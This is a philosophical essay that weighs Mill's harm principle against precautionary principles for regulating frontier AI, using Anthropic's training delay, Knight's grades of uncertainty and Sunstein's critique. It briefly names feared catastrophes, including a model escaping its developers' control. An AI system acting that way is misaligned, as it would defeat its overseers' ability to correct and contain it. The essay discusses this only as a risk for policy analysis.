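# The Precautionary Principle and Mill's Harm Principle as Guides to Uncertain AI Risk

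## Two principles for restraining conduct whose danger is uncertain

The harm principle and the precautionary principle are rules about when people may, or should, restrain conduct that could hurt others. John Stuart Mill proposed the harm principle in *On Liberty* (1859) as a limit on what society may force anyone to do. The precautionary principle developed in environmental policy in the late twentieth century, in response to regulators who had waited for proof of a danger and acted too late. The two principles rarely disagree about familiar dangers, and either can justify a law against drunk driving, but they can conflict when nobody knows how dangerous an activity is.

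Artificial intelligence makes this a practical problem. Suppose a company that has broken no law plans to train a model more capable than any that exists. Some experts fear that the model could cause a catastrophe, and others call the fear speculation. The state has to decide whether it may intervene, and if the worried experts are right, it has to decide before the evidence is available.

AI companies already face decisions much like this one. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data) for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights, which are its numerical parameters,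 and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. There had been no security incident and no credible concern of one. The delay also put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, since by Amodei's account the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company may accept such a delay for any reason it likes, but it's much less clear that a government could rightly have imposed it on an unwilling company when there had been no incident.

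### Frontier AI and what people fear from it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes general-purpose models from narrow systems, which developers train for one specific task. Because newer models keep overtaking the most capable ones, a regulator is usually deciding about a model that nobody has yet been able to examine.

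The main catastrophes people fear are that someone might use a model to build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack they could not have managed alone, or that developers might lose control of a system that acts on its own. Amodei (2026) named both, along with serious economic disruption, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) added large-scale surveillance or control by states or companies in *Dark Speculation*, an analysis of how to estimate such harms.

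Informed people disagree widely about these dangers. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction from AI, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of the fears, "I think this is becoming a panic", in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. By contrast, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, on the ground that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A person can also doubt one catastrophe without doubting the rest. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed extinction by 2030 as fantasy but held that AI already does harm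 and carries many real risks. "Is AI dangerous?" is therefore too coarse a question for a legislator, because the answer and the quality of the evidence may differ for each harm.

### The two principles

Mill's harm principle holds that the "only purpose for which power can be rightfully exercised" over someone against that person's will "is to prevent harm to others". A person's own good, physical or moral, does not justify compulsion, though others may argue or plead with someone who is making a mistake. The principle covers public opinion as well as legal penalties. It also extends to people acting together, because Mill counted the freedom to unite for any purpose that does not harm others among the basic liberties, so it is natural to apply it to a company. Conduct, even in private, is protected only if it affects no one but the person acting, or affects others only with their "free,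 voluntary, and undeceived consent". Training a model that might help a stranger start an epidemic is therefore not protected if the danger is real, since the people who would fall ill have not consented.

Precaution follows the proverb "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces its appeal partly to regulatory failures such as asbestos, where officials disregarded a possible link with lung disease because science had not proved it, and by the time proof arrived it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Moral concern for the environment, human health and future generations also motivated the idea, and an international declaration on the environment adopted it in 1992. Precautionary principles have no single agreed text, but most combine a possible harm, uncertainty about whether it will happen, and a protective measure. Under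 the weakest versions, uncertainty is no excuse for delay, while the strongest require restraint in the face of a possible serious harm until someone shows that the activity is safe.

Both principles depend on what people know about a harm. Mill's principle applies only when there is some harm to prevent. The precautionary principle is for cases in which knowledge of the harm is incomplete, which can happen in several ways.

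### Four grades of knowledge

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) complained that in everyday speech people use "risk" both for chances they can measure and for chances they cannot. He used "risk" only for the measurable ones and called the rest "uncertainty". Later writers have added two more grades.

**Risk**, in this technical sense, is a situation in which people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Sometimes they can calculate the probabilities in advance, as with a fair die. More often they estimate them by counting past cases. Knight borrowed the example of champagne makers, who lose some bottles to bursting. The share that bursts is nearly constant, so the maker treats the loss as a cost of production. Fire insurance works in the same way. No one can tell whether a particular house will burn, but an insurer that covers enough houses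 can predict its losses and set premiums to cover them. AI developers face some risks of this kind. If a model handles millions of similar customer questions, its developer can check a large sample, find the rate of wrong answers, and forecast next month's rate, as long as customers keep asking the same kinds of question.

**Knightian uncertainty** is a situation in which people can name the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Knight wrote that this is usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique", so there is no group of similar cases to count. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, and wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know." He contrasted them with roulette, which is not uncertain in this sense, and the weather, which is only moderately so. The chance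 that a model much more capable than today's will escape its developers' control is uncertain in the same way. People can roughly describe the outcome, but there are no earlier models at that level from which to calculate a frequency, so an expert's estimate of 10% or 40% is an opinion.

Not everyone accepts that this grade exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, rejected Knight's distinction because an observer can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, and can infer those probabilities from their choices. This is true of choices, but acting on a probability doesn't make it well founded. A regulator who has to license or refuse a model will act as if some probability were right, even if there is no sound basis for it. Keynes had already observed that the need to decide compels people to behave as though they had done a calculation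 that they could not do. They assume that the future will resemble the present, or that current opinion correctly sums up the prospects, or they copy everyone else. Keynes thought all three habits were liable to collapse without warning. The first is common in arguments about AI, where people reason that earlier technologies did not end in disaster and so this one won't.

Knight's own position was subtler than the textbook contrast between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. Knight conceded that in an isolated decision, whether the chance can be measured makes no difference to conduct, since the person simply acts on an estimate. But Knight added that sensible people hardly ever treat a decision as isolated. They see it as one of many gambles over which luck will tend to even out, except when it stakes a whole fortune or a life. Risking a catastrophe on the scale that some people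 fear from AI looks like a much larger case of that exception, because the loss could not be spread across many civilisations the way insurers spread fire losses across many houses.

**Bounded uncertainty** lies between these two conditions. People know that a probability falls within some range but know nothing about where in the range it falls. Suppose that a new medicine causes a dangerous reaction in somewhere between one patient in 40,000 and one in 20,000. If ten million people take it, the health service should expect between 250 and 500 cases, and it can plan for that without a more exact figure. Or suppose that testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and every attempt fails. They can conclude with 95% confidence that attempts like those succeed less than about 0.3% of the time, but they can't tell how much less. The bound doesn't cover a cleverer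 kind of attempt that the testers never thought of. The width of the range matters. A probability between 1.99% and 2% is practically a known risk, while one between 1% and 99% is little better than pure uncertainty, where people have no number at all.

**Ignorance** is worse still, because people do not know all the possible outcomes. A builder who lined a house with asbestos before anyone had connected it with lung disease could not have weighed the odds of that disease, because he did not know it was a possible outcome. Carpenter and colleagues hold that frontier AI puts analysts in this position, since nobody has yet seen or imagined many of its possible harms. They contrast it with the testing of a new drug. Doctors may not know how likely a drug is to damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and roughly how serious it is. With frontier AI, the list of possible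 harms is incomplete, and probabilities mean little without a list of the events they apply to.

Describing a danger in detail can move it from one grade to another. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those someone has imagined but that have not occurred, and those on record. To shrink the first group, they propose regular exercises for AI, modelled on one that the United States government already sets for insurers. The insurers must estimate their losses from an invented attack in which a car bomb in central Atlanta, on a given date and street corner, scatters radioactive caesium downwind. No such attack has taken place, but an underwriter can put figures to it once someone has described it in that detail. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to calm some fears and raise others, because a vaguely feared event often looks less likely when someone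 has to spell out the steps. This seems right, but the exercise only turns some ignorance into uncertainty, since the underwriters' figures for an unprecedented event will still be judgments.

None of the four grades captures well the possibility that the danger depends on how people respond to it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) objects to describing AI development as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. It argues that the size of the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. One can accept the general point without sharing Amodei's confidence that good choices can make the risks "very small". If it holds, a government cannot first find out the probability of harm and then decide whether to regulate, because the probability depends partly on what the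 government decides.

### A limit on coercion and a guide to choice

The harm principle and the precautionary principle apply to partly different questions. The harm principle limits coercion. It defines the cases in which society may use force, but does not settle what society should do in those cases. For Mill, an act that hurts others creates only a *prima facie* case for punishment, which other considerations can outweigh. Society may have good reason to hold back, either because the person will on the whole act better when left alone or because the attempt at control "would produce other evils, greater than those which it would prevent". A precautionary principle guides a choice among options when knowledge is poor, and that choice may not involve force.

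Anthropic's six-week delay shows the difference. Nobody coerced the company, so the harm principle had no work to do, while the delay was precautionary in the plainest sense. (Mill would not have been indifferent to it. Where society has good reason not to enforce a duty to others, Mill wanted the agent's own conscience to take over, and to judge all the more strictly.)

The two principles answer different questions, so they can agree. Suppose tests show that a model gives novices working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, and the company plans to release the model anyway. Mill's principle permits the state to stop the release, and every version of the precautionary principle recommends stopping it.

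The two principles can also conflict. If no test has found a danger but experts describe a route to disaster that nobody can rule out, a strong precautionary principle supports halting the training run, while a strict follower of Mill may reply that there is not yet any harm for the state to prevent. The principles can also conflict over an adult who wants to spend every evening with an AI companion that might damage the user's own health. Mill's principle rules out forcing the adult to stop, however strong the evidence, whereas precaution on behalf of human health has no built-in exemption for people who endanger only themselves.

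The two principles can also be combined. A legislature could use the harm principle to decide whether it may use compulsion at all, and then a precautionary rule to choose among the remaining measures, from a duty to report test results up to a ban. This works only if the harm principle permits compulsion against uncertain dangers. Mill's formula in chapter I, the prevention of harm to others, doesn't specify how likely or how well evidenced the harm must be. He comes closest in chapter IV, with the phrase "a definite risk of damage", and a frontier developer's freedom to train its next model could depend on what "definite" means.

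## What Mill meant by a "definite risk of damage"

The phrase "a definite risk of damage" comes from Mill's reply to an objection. Chapter IV of *On Liberty* distinguishes the part of a person's life that concerns only that person from the part that concerns others. Mill expected many readers to deny that the two can be separated, since nobody lives in isolation. A man who ruins his health or fortune hurts the people who depend on him, may end up living on charity, and sets a bad example. If all of this counts as harm to others, the harm principle lets the state police drinking, gambling and idleness, and protects very little liberty.

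Mill accepted that the harm people do to themselves can seriously affect those around them, but he thought it became a matter for blame or punishment only when they also broke "a distinct and assignable obligation" to someone else. For example, a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to pay his debts or support his family deserves blame, and perhaps punishment, for failing his creditors or family, not for the extravagance itself. He would be just as guilty if he had put the money into a prudent investment instead. Similarly, the law should not punish anyone simply for being drunk, but it should punish a soldier or a policeman who is drunk on duty. Mill concluded that whenever there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public, the case leaves the province of liberty and enters that of morality or law.

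Mill contrasted a definite risk of damage with the "merely contingent" or "constructive" injury that people do to society when they break no specific duty to the public and cause no perceptible hurt to any assignable individual except themselves. An assignable individual is a particular person whom someone could identify. In law, "constructive" describes something that a court treats as present although it is not, as when a judge holds that a buyer had notice of a defect because he ought to have found it. A critic has to argue that a constructive injury exists, for example by saying that a drinker has deprived the public of the useful work he would have done sober. Mill answered that society does not claim a right to that work, and that it can bear the inconvenience for the sake of freedom.

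Riley writes in *John Stuart Mill* that commentators usually infer from the harm principle that society has no authority over conduct that poses no definite risk of harm to others, though other inferences are possible. If the usual inference is right, a company could avoid regulation by showing that the danger from its product was not definite.

### Four readings of "definite"

Mill did not define the word. It could mean any of these things:

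- The damage is highly probable.
- Its probability is measurable, so that someone can state the odds or at least confine them to a range.
- It is specific, because one can point to the people who would suffer or name the duty that the conduct breaks.
- There is evidence for it, as opposed to conjecture.

A risk often has one of these qualities without another. An engineer may know that a boiler has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding, which is a well-measured but low risk. A threatening letter to a named man poses a specific risk even if nobody can say how likely the writer is to act on it.

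Reading "definite risk" as high probability fits Mill's text badly. On most nights a drunken constable on a quiet street would do no damage, but Mill would still punish him. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a paper on whom the harm principle allows society to restrain, mentions the possibility that some damage is certain in such a case, because the public has lost protection it had a right to expect. On that reading, the broken duty makes the damage definite, however likely or unlikely a burglary was. High probability isn't enough either. In a large town, some heavy drinkers will almost certainly do less work than they would have done sober, but Mill did not think that loss justified restricting their liberty. When he returned to the subject in chapter V, he wrote only of "probability of damage". That could mean that damage is likely, but Riley (1998), in *Mill on Liberty*, takes the standard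 to be a "reasonable probability" of perceptible damage, which seems closer to Mill's examples.

The text gives even less support to reading "definite" as "measurable." Mill gives no figure or frequency in any of his examples, and Knight did not separate measurable from unmeasurable chances until more than sixty years later. Two sentences before the famous clause, Mill wrote of a person who makes himself unfit to perform "some definite duty" to the public. "Definite" there means that law or custom has fixed what the person must do, not that anyone can measure the duty, and it would be odd if the word changed its meaning two sentences later. So a company cannot rely on Mill to argue that a risk is indefinite merely because no one has put a number on it.

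Reading "definite" as "specific" has the best support. Within a page, Mill used "distinct and assignable obligation", "definite duty", "specific duty" and "assignable individual" to mark off the cases in which society may act. But the victims need not be identifiable. An injury is merely constructive if it breaks no specific duty to the public *and* hurts no assignable person, so breaking such a duty or hurting such a person is enough to make it definite. *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that in *Utilitarianism* Mill analysed the violation of a right as a hurt to "some assignable person or persons" together with a demand for punishment. The chapter IV clause is wider, because it includes damage to the public at large. The damage does not have to violate a right either. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* points out that Mill allowed public opinion to punish acts that hurt others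 without violating any of their rights.

On this reading, breaking a duty to the public makes damage definite, so a legislature might create definite damage just by declaring a new duty. Mill saw this danger in a claim by the secretary of a temperance association, the Alliance, that the drink trade invaded his "social rights", including his right to security, because it constantly stirred up disorder. Mill called the principle monstrous and said that it would justify any violation of liberty. Riley requires perceptible damage that exists independently of whatever rights the majority chooses to recognise. This prevents a legislature from turning disapproval into injury, but still lets it impose a duty to avoid poisoning people, since poisoning is perceptible damage whatever the law says.

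The requirement of evidence is less explicit, but Mill's applications in chapter V depend on it. He wrote of a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime", of a bridge that someone had "ascertained to be unsafe", and of a drinker with a conviction for violence. In each case somebody has observed something about that particular person or thing. Evidence about a whole class of people is not enough for severe measures. Mill opposed a ban on selling poison despite excellent evidence that some buyers were murderers.

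The best reading combines two of the four: a risk is definite when someone can say whose interests or what duty is at stake, and can give grounds for thinking that the conduct endangers them. Mill set no minimum probability, though probability still matters to what society should do about the risk.

A risk is not contingent in Mill's sense merely because the injury depends on someone else's later choice. If it were, anyone who merely supplies a dangerous tool would be let off. Scholars disagree about this. D. G. Brown held that the harm principle permits interference only with conduct that causes harm, while David Lyons held that it permits any interference that prevents harm. Mark Tunick has recently defended a strict version of Brown's view, in which society may restrain only the proximate cause. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* replies with cases in which Mill went further. He would punish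 the drunk policeman, although burglars would do the stealing. In a letter of 1868 he wanted stronger law against receivers of stolen goods, on the ground that there could be no professional thieves without them. He would also punish a person who instigates a crime, though only if the crime has followed and there is "at least a probable connexion" between the two. Perhaps one or two of these cases can be redescribed to fit Tunick's view, but together they are hard to reconcile with it.

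### When a risk justifies restraint

Mill began chapter V by reminding readers that damage to others, or the probability of it, is necessary for interference but not sufficient. Someone who wins a post in an overcrowded profession, or does best in a competitive examination, profits from the losers' wasted effort and disappointment. Society allows this and intervenes only against fraud, treachery and force. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* argues that these losses must be real harms, because otherwise the example would not show that harm is insufficient. Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, reads the chapter IV examples in the same way, with a broken obligation making intervention a question to consider but not enough to justify it.

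Mill placed commerce within society's reach because "trade is a social act": whoever sells goods to the public affects other people's interests. He favoured free trade because controls on price and manufacture usually fail to achieve their purpose, a reason he distinguished from the principle of liberty. He thought the state may in principle act against adulterated goods, require sanitary precautions and make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs. He did object on grounds of liberty to bans on drink, opium or poison, but only on behalf of the buyer, who loses the use of the product, and he denied that such bans wrong the seller. He treated production for trade the same way as trade itself, so a firm that trains an AI model in order to sell access to it would have trouble claiming that its work was private until release.

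Mill also took it as undisputed that governments may take precautions against crime before anyone commits it. He thought this power much more open to abuse than the power to punish, because almost any legitimate freedom can be represented, "and fairly too", as making some offence easier. An official could therefore stretch the power without lying. Evening classes for locksmiths, for example, do make burglary a little easier. If a true statement of that kind were enough to justify restraint, almost any activity could be restricted. Punishment is limited by the need to prove an act in court, but people have to set the limits on prevention themselves.

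### The unsafe bridge

Mill then turned from crime to accidents. Suppose an officer sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill held that the officer may seize him and turn him back without any real infringement of his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If harm is only a danger and not a certainty, the officer may warn the man but should then let him go, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

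In this passage, Mill requires certainty before the officer uses force because the man is risking only himself. An opponent of precaution could easily quote it as though Mill required certainty before any use of force. When there is only a danger, Mill wrote, "no one but the person himself can judge" whether the motive for running the risk is good enough. The man on the bridge may have an urgent errand, and he is the one who falls if the planks give way. Suppose instead that a coach full of passengers is approaching, and only the driver knows the bridge is unsafe. His errand may be just as urgent, but his willingness to run the risk can't settle the matter for passengers who would drown with him and have not agreed to it. Nothing in Mill's reasoning requires the officer to wait until the collapse is certain in this case. But it doesn't follow that the officer may stop every coach at the slightest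 doubt, since Mill did not discuss danger to third parties in this example.

Riley goes a little further than Mill in the case of the lone walker, since Mill authorised seizure only where the danger was already established. The officer often will not know how weak the bridge is or how much the walker knows about it, and may never find out without stopping him. Riley thinks it reasonable to hold him long enough to make sure he has heard the warning, after which he may do as he likes. If Riley is right, a short compulsory delay for the sake of information can be legitimate while the facts are still unclear, even when the person who wants to go ahead is the only one at risk.

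### Poisons, drunkards and dealers

Mill's poison example is a better guide to third-party danger than his bridge example, because poison can kill people other than the buyer. Mill judged each rule by how much it would burden honest buyers. If people used poisons only for murder, the state could forbid anyone to make or sell them. But poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would apply to everyone. Mill accepted a compulsory warning label, because no buyer can want to be unaware that the contents are poisonous. He rejected a rule that buyers must always produce a medical certificate, because it would make poison expensive for every legitimate user and impossible for some of them to get.

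He preferred what Jeremy Bentham had called "preappointed evidence", meaning evidence that the law makes people create in advance in case of a later dispute, such as the signatures of witnesses on a contract. The seller of a poison might have to write down the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact kind and quantity, and the purpose that the buyer gave. If there was no prescription, a third person might have to be present. None of this physically prevents a murderer from buying arsenic. It makes the murderer easier to catch, and so less likely to try, while an honest customer loses a few minutes. (Some duties on AI developers to keep records and report incidents work in a similar way.)

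Mill would probably say that the register doesn't need the kind of justification that a ban or a punishment needs, because it hardly restricts anyone's liberty. He wrote that it involved no infringement "worth taking into account" for people who want the poison for legitimate purposes. This would make the register consistent with the reading of "definite" given above, even though nearly every customer is innocent and the seller has no evidence against any of them. In practice Mill asked for stronger evidence for heavier burdens, although he never stated this as a rule.

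Mill allowed a heavier restriction on the violent drunkard, based on stronger evidence. Once a court has convicted someone of violence while drunk, he thought, the law may penalise that person merely for being found drunk again, and may punish any further drunken offence more severely. Mill considered getting drunk to be itself "a crime against others" for such a person. Riley explains that the person's own history shows a "significant probability" that drinking will lead to violence. A single conviction is enough, though nobody could calculate a rate from it. Other drinkers remain free, even though some of them will become violent for the first time. Mill's method therefore gets its evidence about each individual only after someone has been harmed, which a society can tolerate when the harm is common assault.

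The state may restrict a dealer in alcohol, on the other hand, even if he has not hurt anybody. Mill opposed prohibition because people who drink responsibly need someone to sell to them. But dealers profit from excess, and he called their interest in promoting it "a real evil" that justifies restrictions and guarantees which would otherwise infringe liberty. Riley suggests that the guarantees might include posting warnings and refusing to serve customers who are already drunk. Where people drink on the premises, Mill would limit the trade to persons of known good conduct, regulate opening hours so that the police can keep watch, and withdraw the licence of a keeper who repeatedly lets fights break out. So he took the temperance secretary's complaint about disorder seriously, up to a point. But he would not reduce the number of beer-houses simply to make drink harder to find, as this inconveniences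 everyone because some would abuse easy access. For the same reason he opposed taxes meant only to discourage drinking, though he accepted taxes on drink that raised needed revenue.

### The growth of state power

Mill ended the book with objections to government action that apply even when it restrains nobody. The most cogent, he thought, was "the great evil of adding unnecessarily to its power". Each new function gives the state influence over more people's hopes and fears, and turns more of the ambitious into its hangers-on. If the government ran the railways, banks, universities and large companies, the country would be free only in name, even with a free press and an elected legislature. Efficient administration would increase the danger, because the ablest people would all work for the state, leaving no one equally able outside to criticise it.

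Mill aimed this argument at governments that do things for people, so it is not directly an objection to safety laws. It still applies in part, because an office that grants licences also influences the hopes and fears of everyone who needs one. The word "unnecessarily" makes the argument a consideration to weigh, not a veto. Mill's practical standard was to spread power as widely as efficiency allows while centralising information as much as possible. A central body should have the right to know everything that local officers do, and should share what each district learns with the others. Its only power should be to make officers obey the laws passed by the legislature. Mill proposed this for local government, and applying it to private companies requires a further argument. He did allow one exception that is relevant to dangerous industries. He approved of stronger powers for the Poor Law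 Board, which supervised relief of the poor in England, because a district that managed its poor badly would spread pauperism to its neighbours.

### A small chance of an enormous harm

These dangers are all familiar. They hurt a few people at a time, and society survives and learns from them. The poisons register is useful only if people survive to consult it after a murder, and the restriction on the drunkard begins after his first assault. Neither would help much against a danger whose first occurrence was a disaster for everybody.

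Mill's clause covers damage to the public, so it could include a danger to everyone. His reason for tolerating contingent injury, that society can bear it, also fails when the injury is ruinous. But that failure alone does not justify force. The state would still need grounds for thinking that this conduct endangers people, and an expert's worry might not be enough without a test result or a worked-out route to disaster to support it. Mill asked for little evidence when a restriction was a light burden and for more when it was a heavy one. He did not consider a case in which the evidence is thin, the burden is heavy and the possible loss is practically unlimited.

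The nearest Mill came to discussing a danger to civilisation was at the end of chapter IV, where he responded to a writer who had proposed a "civilizade", a crusade for civilisation, against the polygamous Mormons. Mill strongly disapproved of polygamy, but thought it absurd to fear that barbarism would revive and conquer civilisation. He added that if a civilisation was too degenerate to stand up for itself, the sooner it ended the better. The passage is poor evidence that he would have dismissed modern fears of catastrophe as readily. The Mormons lived in a remote desert, the supposed threat was that their way of life would spread, and missionaries could oppose it by preaching. Mill could also appeal to history, because civilisation had already won when barbarism had the world to itself. A new technology has no comparable record, and some dangers, such as epidemics, can't be stopped by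 preaching.

Ten observes that Mill gave no precise principles for deciding when society should use its authority. When Mill did require people to prevent harm, as in saving a life or protecting the defenceless, the harm was grave and the burden on the person compelled was slight and temporary. Ten doubts that Mill would have accepted every sacrifice that reduced total harm. A test case is John Harris's imaginary lottery, which selects a person at random to give up vital organs so that two or more patients can live. Ten infers from a few of Mill's scattered remarks that what society takes from one person should not exceed the harm it spares each person who benefits.

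If a catastrophe were certain, Ten's limit would not prevent anyone from halting a company's project, since the company would lose much less than each person who would otherwise die. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the result depends heavily on whether one compares the company's loss with a death or with a ten-thousandth of a death, and neither Mill nor Ten's limit specifies which comparison to make. Mill gave no rule for discounting a harm by its probability, though Joel Feinberg and Robert Nozick later tried to supply one. He also gave no rule for cases in which nobody knows the probability.

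## Weak and strong precaution, and the charges of emptiness and paralysis

Precautionary principles are meant to supply the rule that Mill lacked for harms of unknown probability. Critics think they are bound to fail, because weak precaution is empty, since everyone already accepts it, and strong precaution is paralysing, since it forbids every option, including the precautions themselves. Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this pair of charges the dilemma objection. The objection's force against a given version of the principle depends on what that version contains.

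### Damage, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued that every precautionary principle has the same three parts. As Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, a damage condition specifies the harm people fear from an activity, a knowledge condition specifies how much they must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy specifies what they should then do.

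Changing any of the three makes a principle weaker or stronger. Suppose a rule forbids developers to release a model if tests show it can help a novice make a germ that would kill thousands. The rule would be stronger if it also covered germs that would only make people ill, if an expert's argument could trigger it without any test, or if it required the developer to stop training models altogether. A principle can also be strong in one part and weak in another. For example, a rule that developers must publish their test results whenever a single expert raises a doubt needs hardly any evidence, but it requires little of developers.

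The legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted precautionary principles into four kinds, mainly by remedy. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, an influential attack on strong precaution, adopts Stewart's list. Applied to a company that wants to train a new model, it would run like this:

- Uncertainty about the danger does not prevent the state from regulating the training.
- The company must leave a margin of safety, staying below the level of capability at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
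- The company must use the best safeguards available unless it can show that there is no appreciable risk.
- The company may not train the model at all unless it can show that there is no appreciable risk.

The two most quoted texts on the precautionary principle come from a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 and a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. Sunstein criticizes a stronger version of the principle than either text states.

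| | Rio Principle 15 | Wingspread statement | Strong version that Sunstein attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to health or the environment | Any risk to health, safety or the environment |
| Knowledge | There is a threat, but science is not fully certain of it | There is a threat, but science has not fully established some of the causes and effects | The risk is possible and minimally plausible, even if the evidence is speculative |
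| Remedy | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures | Regulate, even at high cost |

Rio Principle 15 is weak mainly because it rules out a reason for delay but does not require anyone to act. The Wingspread statement calls for action and places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, but it does not specify what the precautions should be or how much they may cost.

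### Whether weak precaution is empty

Sunstein accepts weak precaution but regards it as a truism. People install smoke alarms without being sure there will be a fire, and governments spend heavily to prevent terrorist attacks that may never come. If no reasonable person demands certainty before taking a precaution, a principle against demanding it adds little to what people already believe.

But some people do demand certainty. Sunstein cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that no one should take any step against global warming that had economic costs until they were sure it was really a problem. He therefore grants that weak precaution is useful against public confusion, and against industries that insist on unambiguous proof of harm because it suits them. So the charge is only that the principle is trivial for people who are already reasonable and don't need it.

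A better version of the charge is that someone can obey weak precaution without ever taking a precaution. Turner and Hartzell, following Carl Cranor, point out that a person who does nothing about a danger still complies with Rio Principle 15, provided they do not cite scientific uncertainty as the reason. A minister could refuse to regulate AI because regulation is expensive, or because foreign rivals would benefit, without violating the principle.

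Steel replies that weak precaution restricts how people decide, even though it does not determine the decision, and he therefore calls it a meta-principle. If uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, a government should avoid any method that stalls under uncertainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives cost-benefit analysis as an example, since an analyst without numerical probabilities cannot weight outcomes by their likelihood. Suppose an AI regulator promises to act as soon as it has a reliable estimate of the probability that developers will lose control of a model. It may never get one, so weak precaution requires it to decide some other way.

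Steel's reply is effective against a regulator who waits for well-founded probabilities. It is less effective against one who follows Savage and Friedman and acts on a best guess, because that regulator has no need to wait. Weak precaution gives no reason to prefer a cautious guess to a bold one. It is therefore a real but modest constraint, and its practical importance depends on how often people have used uncertainty as an excuse for not acting.

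### The record of late action

They have used it often, according to *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a two-volume collection of case studies. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the second volume, reports that only five of the 34 cases describe precautionary action, such as France's 1984 ban on tributyltin, a toxic compound. In most of the others, action came late, typically decades after the early warnings. Scientists and officials argued from the 1940s to the 1980s before governments applied what was known about smoking and lung cancer. By then the harm was no longer in doubt, so it was too late for precaution.

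Leaded petrol shows how uncertainty can last. Senior public health scientists warned against it in 1925, but the industry then kept a virtual monopoly on research into its effects until the 1970s, which left regulators dependent on evidence from the companies they were supposed to regulate. Asbestos companies, among others, defended their products by exaggerating the doubts in the science. Neglect can also prolong uncertainty without any bad faith, because if hardly anyone funds research into a danger, the evidence will stay thin whether or not the danger is real. Over two decades, the European Union spent only about 3% of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying their possible hazards.

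Regulators did sometimes act promptly, as they did against vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, and the pesticide DBCP after four to seven cases of a very rare cancer or of reduced sperm counts. But those people had already been harmed, and their injuries were unusual enough to point to a cause. Regulators have no such clue when a hazard only slightly raises the rate of a common disease.

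The collection can't show how often early warnings turn out to be right, because many of its cases involve substances now known to be hazardous. (The second volume examines 88 alleged false alarms to try to correct for this, and the agency thinks they too support precaution.) Precaution also wouldn't have prevented every disaster. *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms* (Ahteensuu, 2007) reports Daniel Bodansky's objection that scientists at first believed the pesticide DDT and the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer were harmless to the environment. A cautious regulator would have approved them, because nobody had tested for the right effects. These were cases of ignorance, in the terms used earlier, and a principle for responding to suspected threats can't help before anyone suspects a threat.

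Still, the record is good evidence against the charge of triviality, since powerful people have repeatedly treated lack of proof as a reason to wait. It also suggests that weak precaution is not enough, because the agency found that continuing to use the product looked profitable to the industry in virtually every case. A company that can no longer cite uncertainty will look for another excuse, and the Rio text allows it to use one. This is a reason to want a stronger principle that tells people what to do.

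### How strong precaution comes to forbid everything

Sunstein objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all." It requires the state to regulate whenever there is a possible risk, but regulation creates risks of its own, so the principle rules out both the danger and the protection against it. Nuclear power might cause a catastrophe, but a country that bans it may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Strict testing protects patients from bad drugs, but it also delays good ones, and people could die waiting for them. Reducing the arsenic allowed in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion might have saved more than a hundred lives a year, or as few as five. It would also have cost over $200 million a year, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would drive some people to private wells with even more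 arsenic in them.

Some of these effects are speculative, but refusing a product can plainly be dangerous too. Ahteensuu repeats Sunstein's example of Zambia, which in 2002 turned down thousands of tons of American corn because some of it was probably genetically modified. In a conservative World Health Organization scenario, at least 35,000 Zambians would starve if the country could not find more corn.

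Many people find strong precaution helpful even if it forbids everything. Sunstein argues that this is because they notice only some of the risks. They fear losses more than they value equal gains, assume that nature is benign, and focus on whatever danger comes easily to mind. The principle then seems to favor one course of action because they overlook the risks of taking it.

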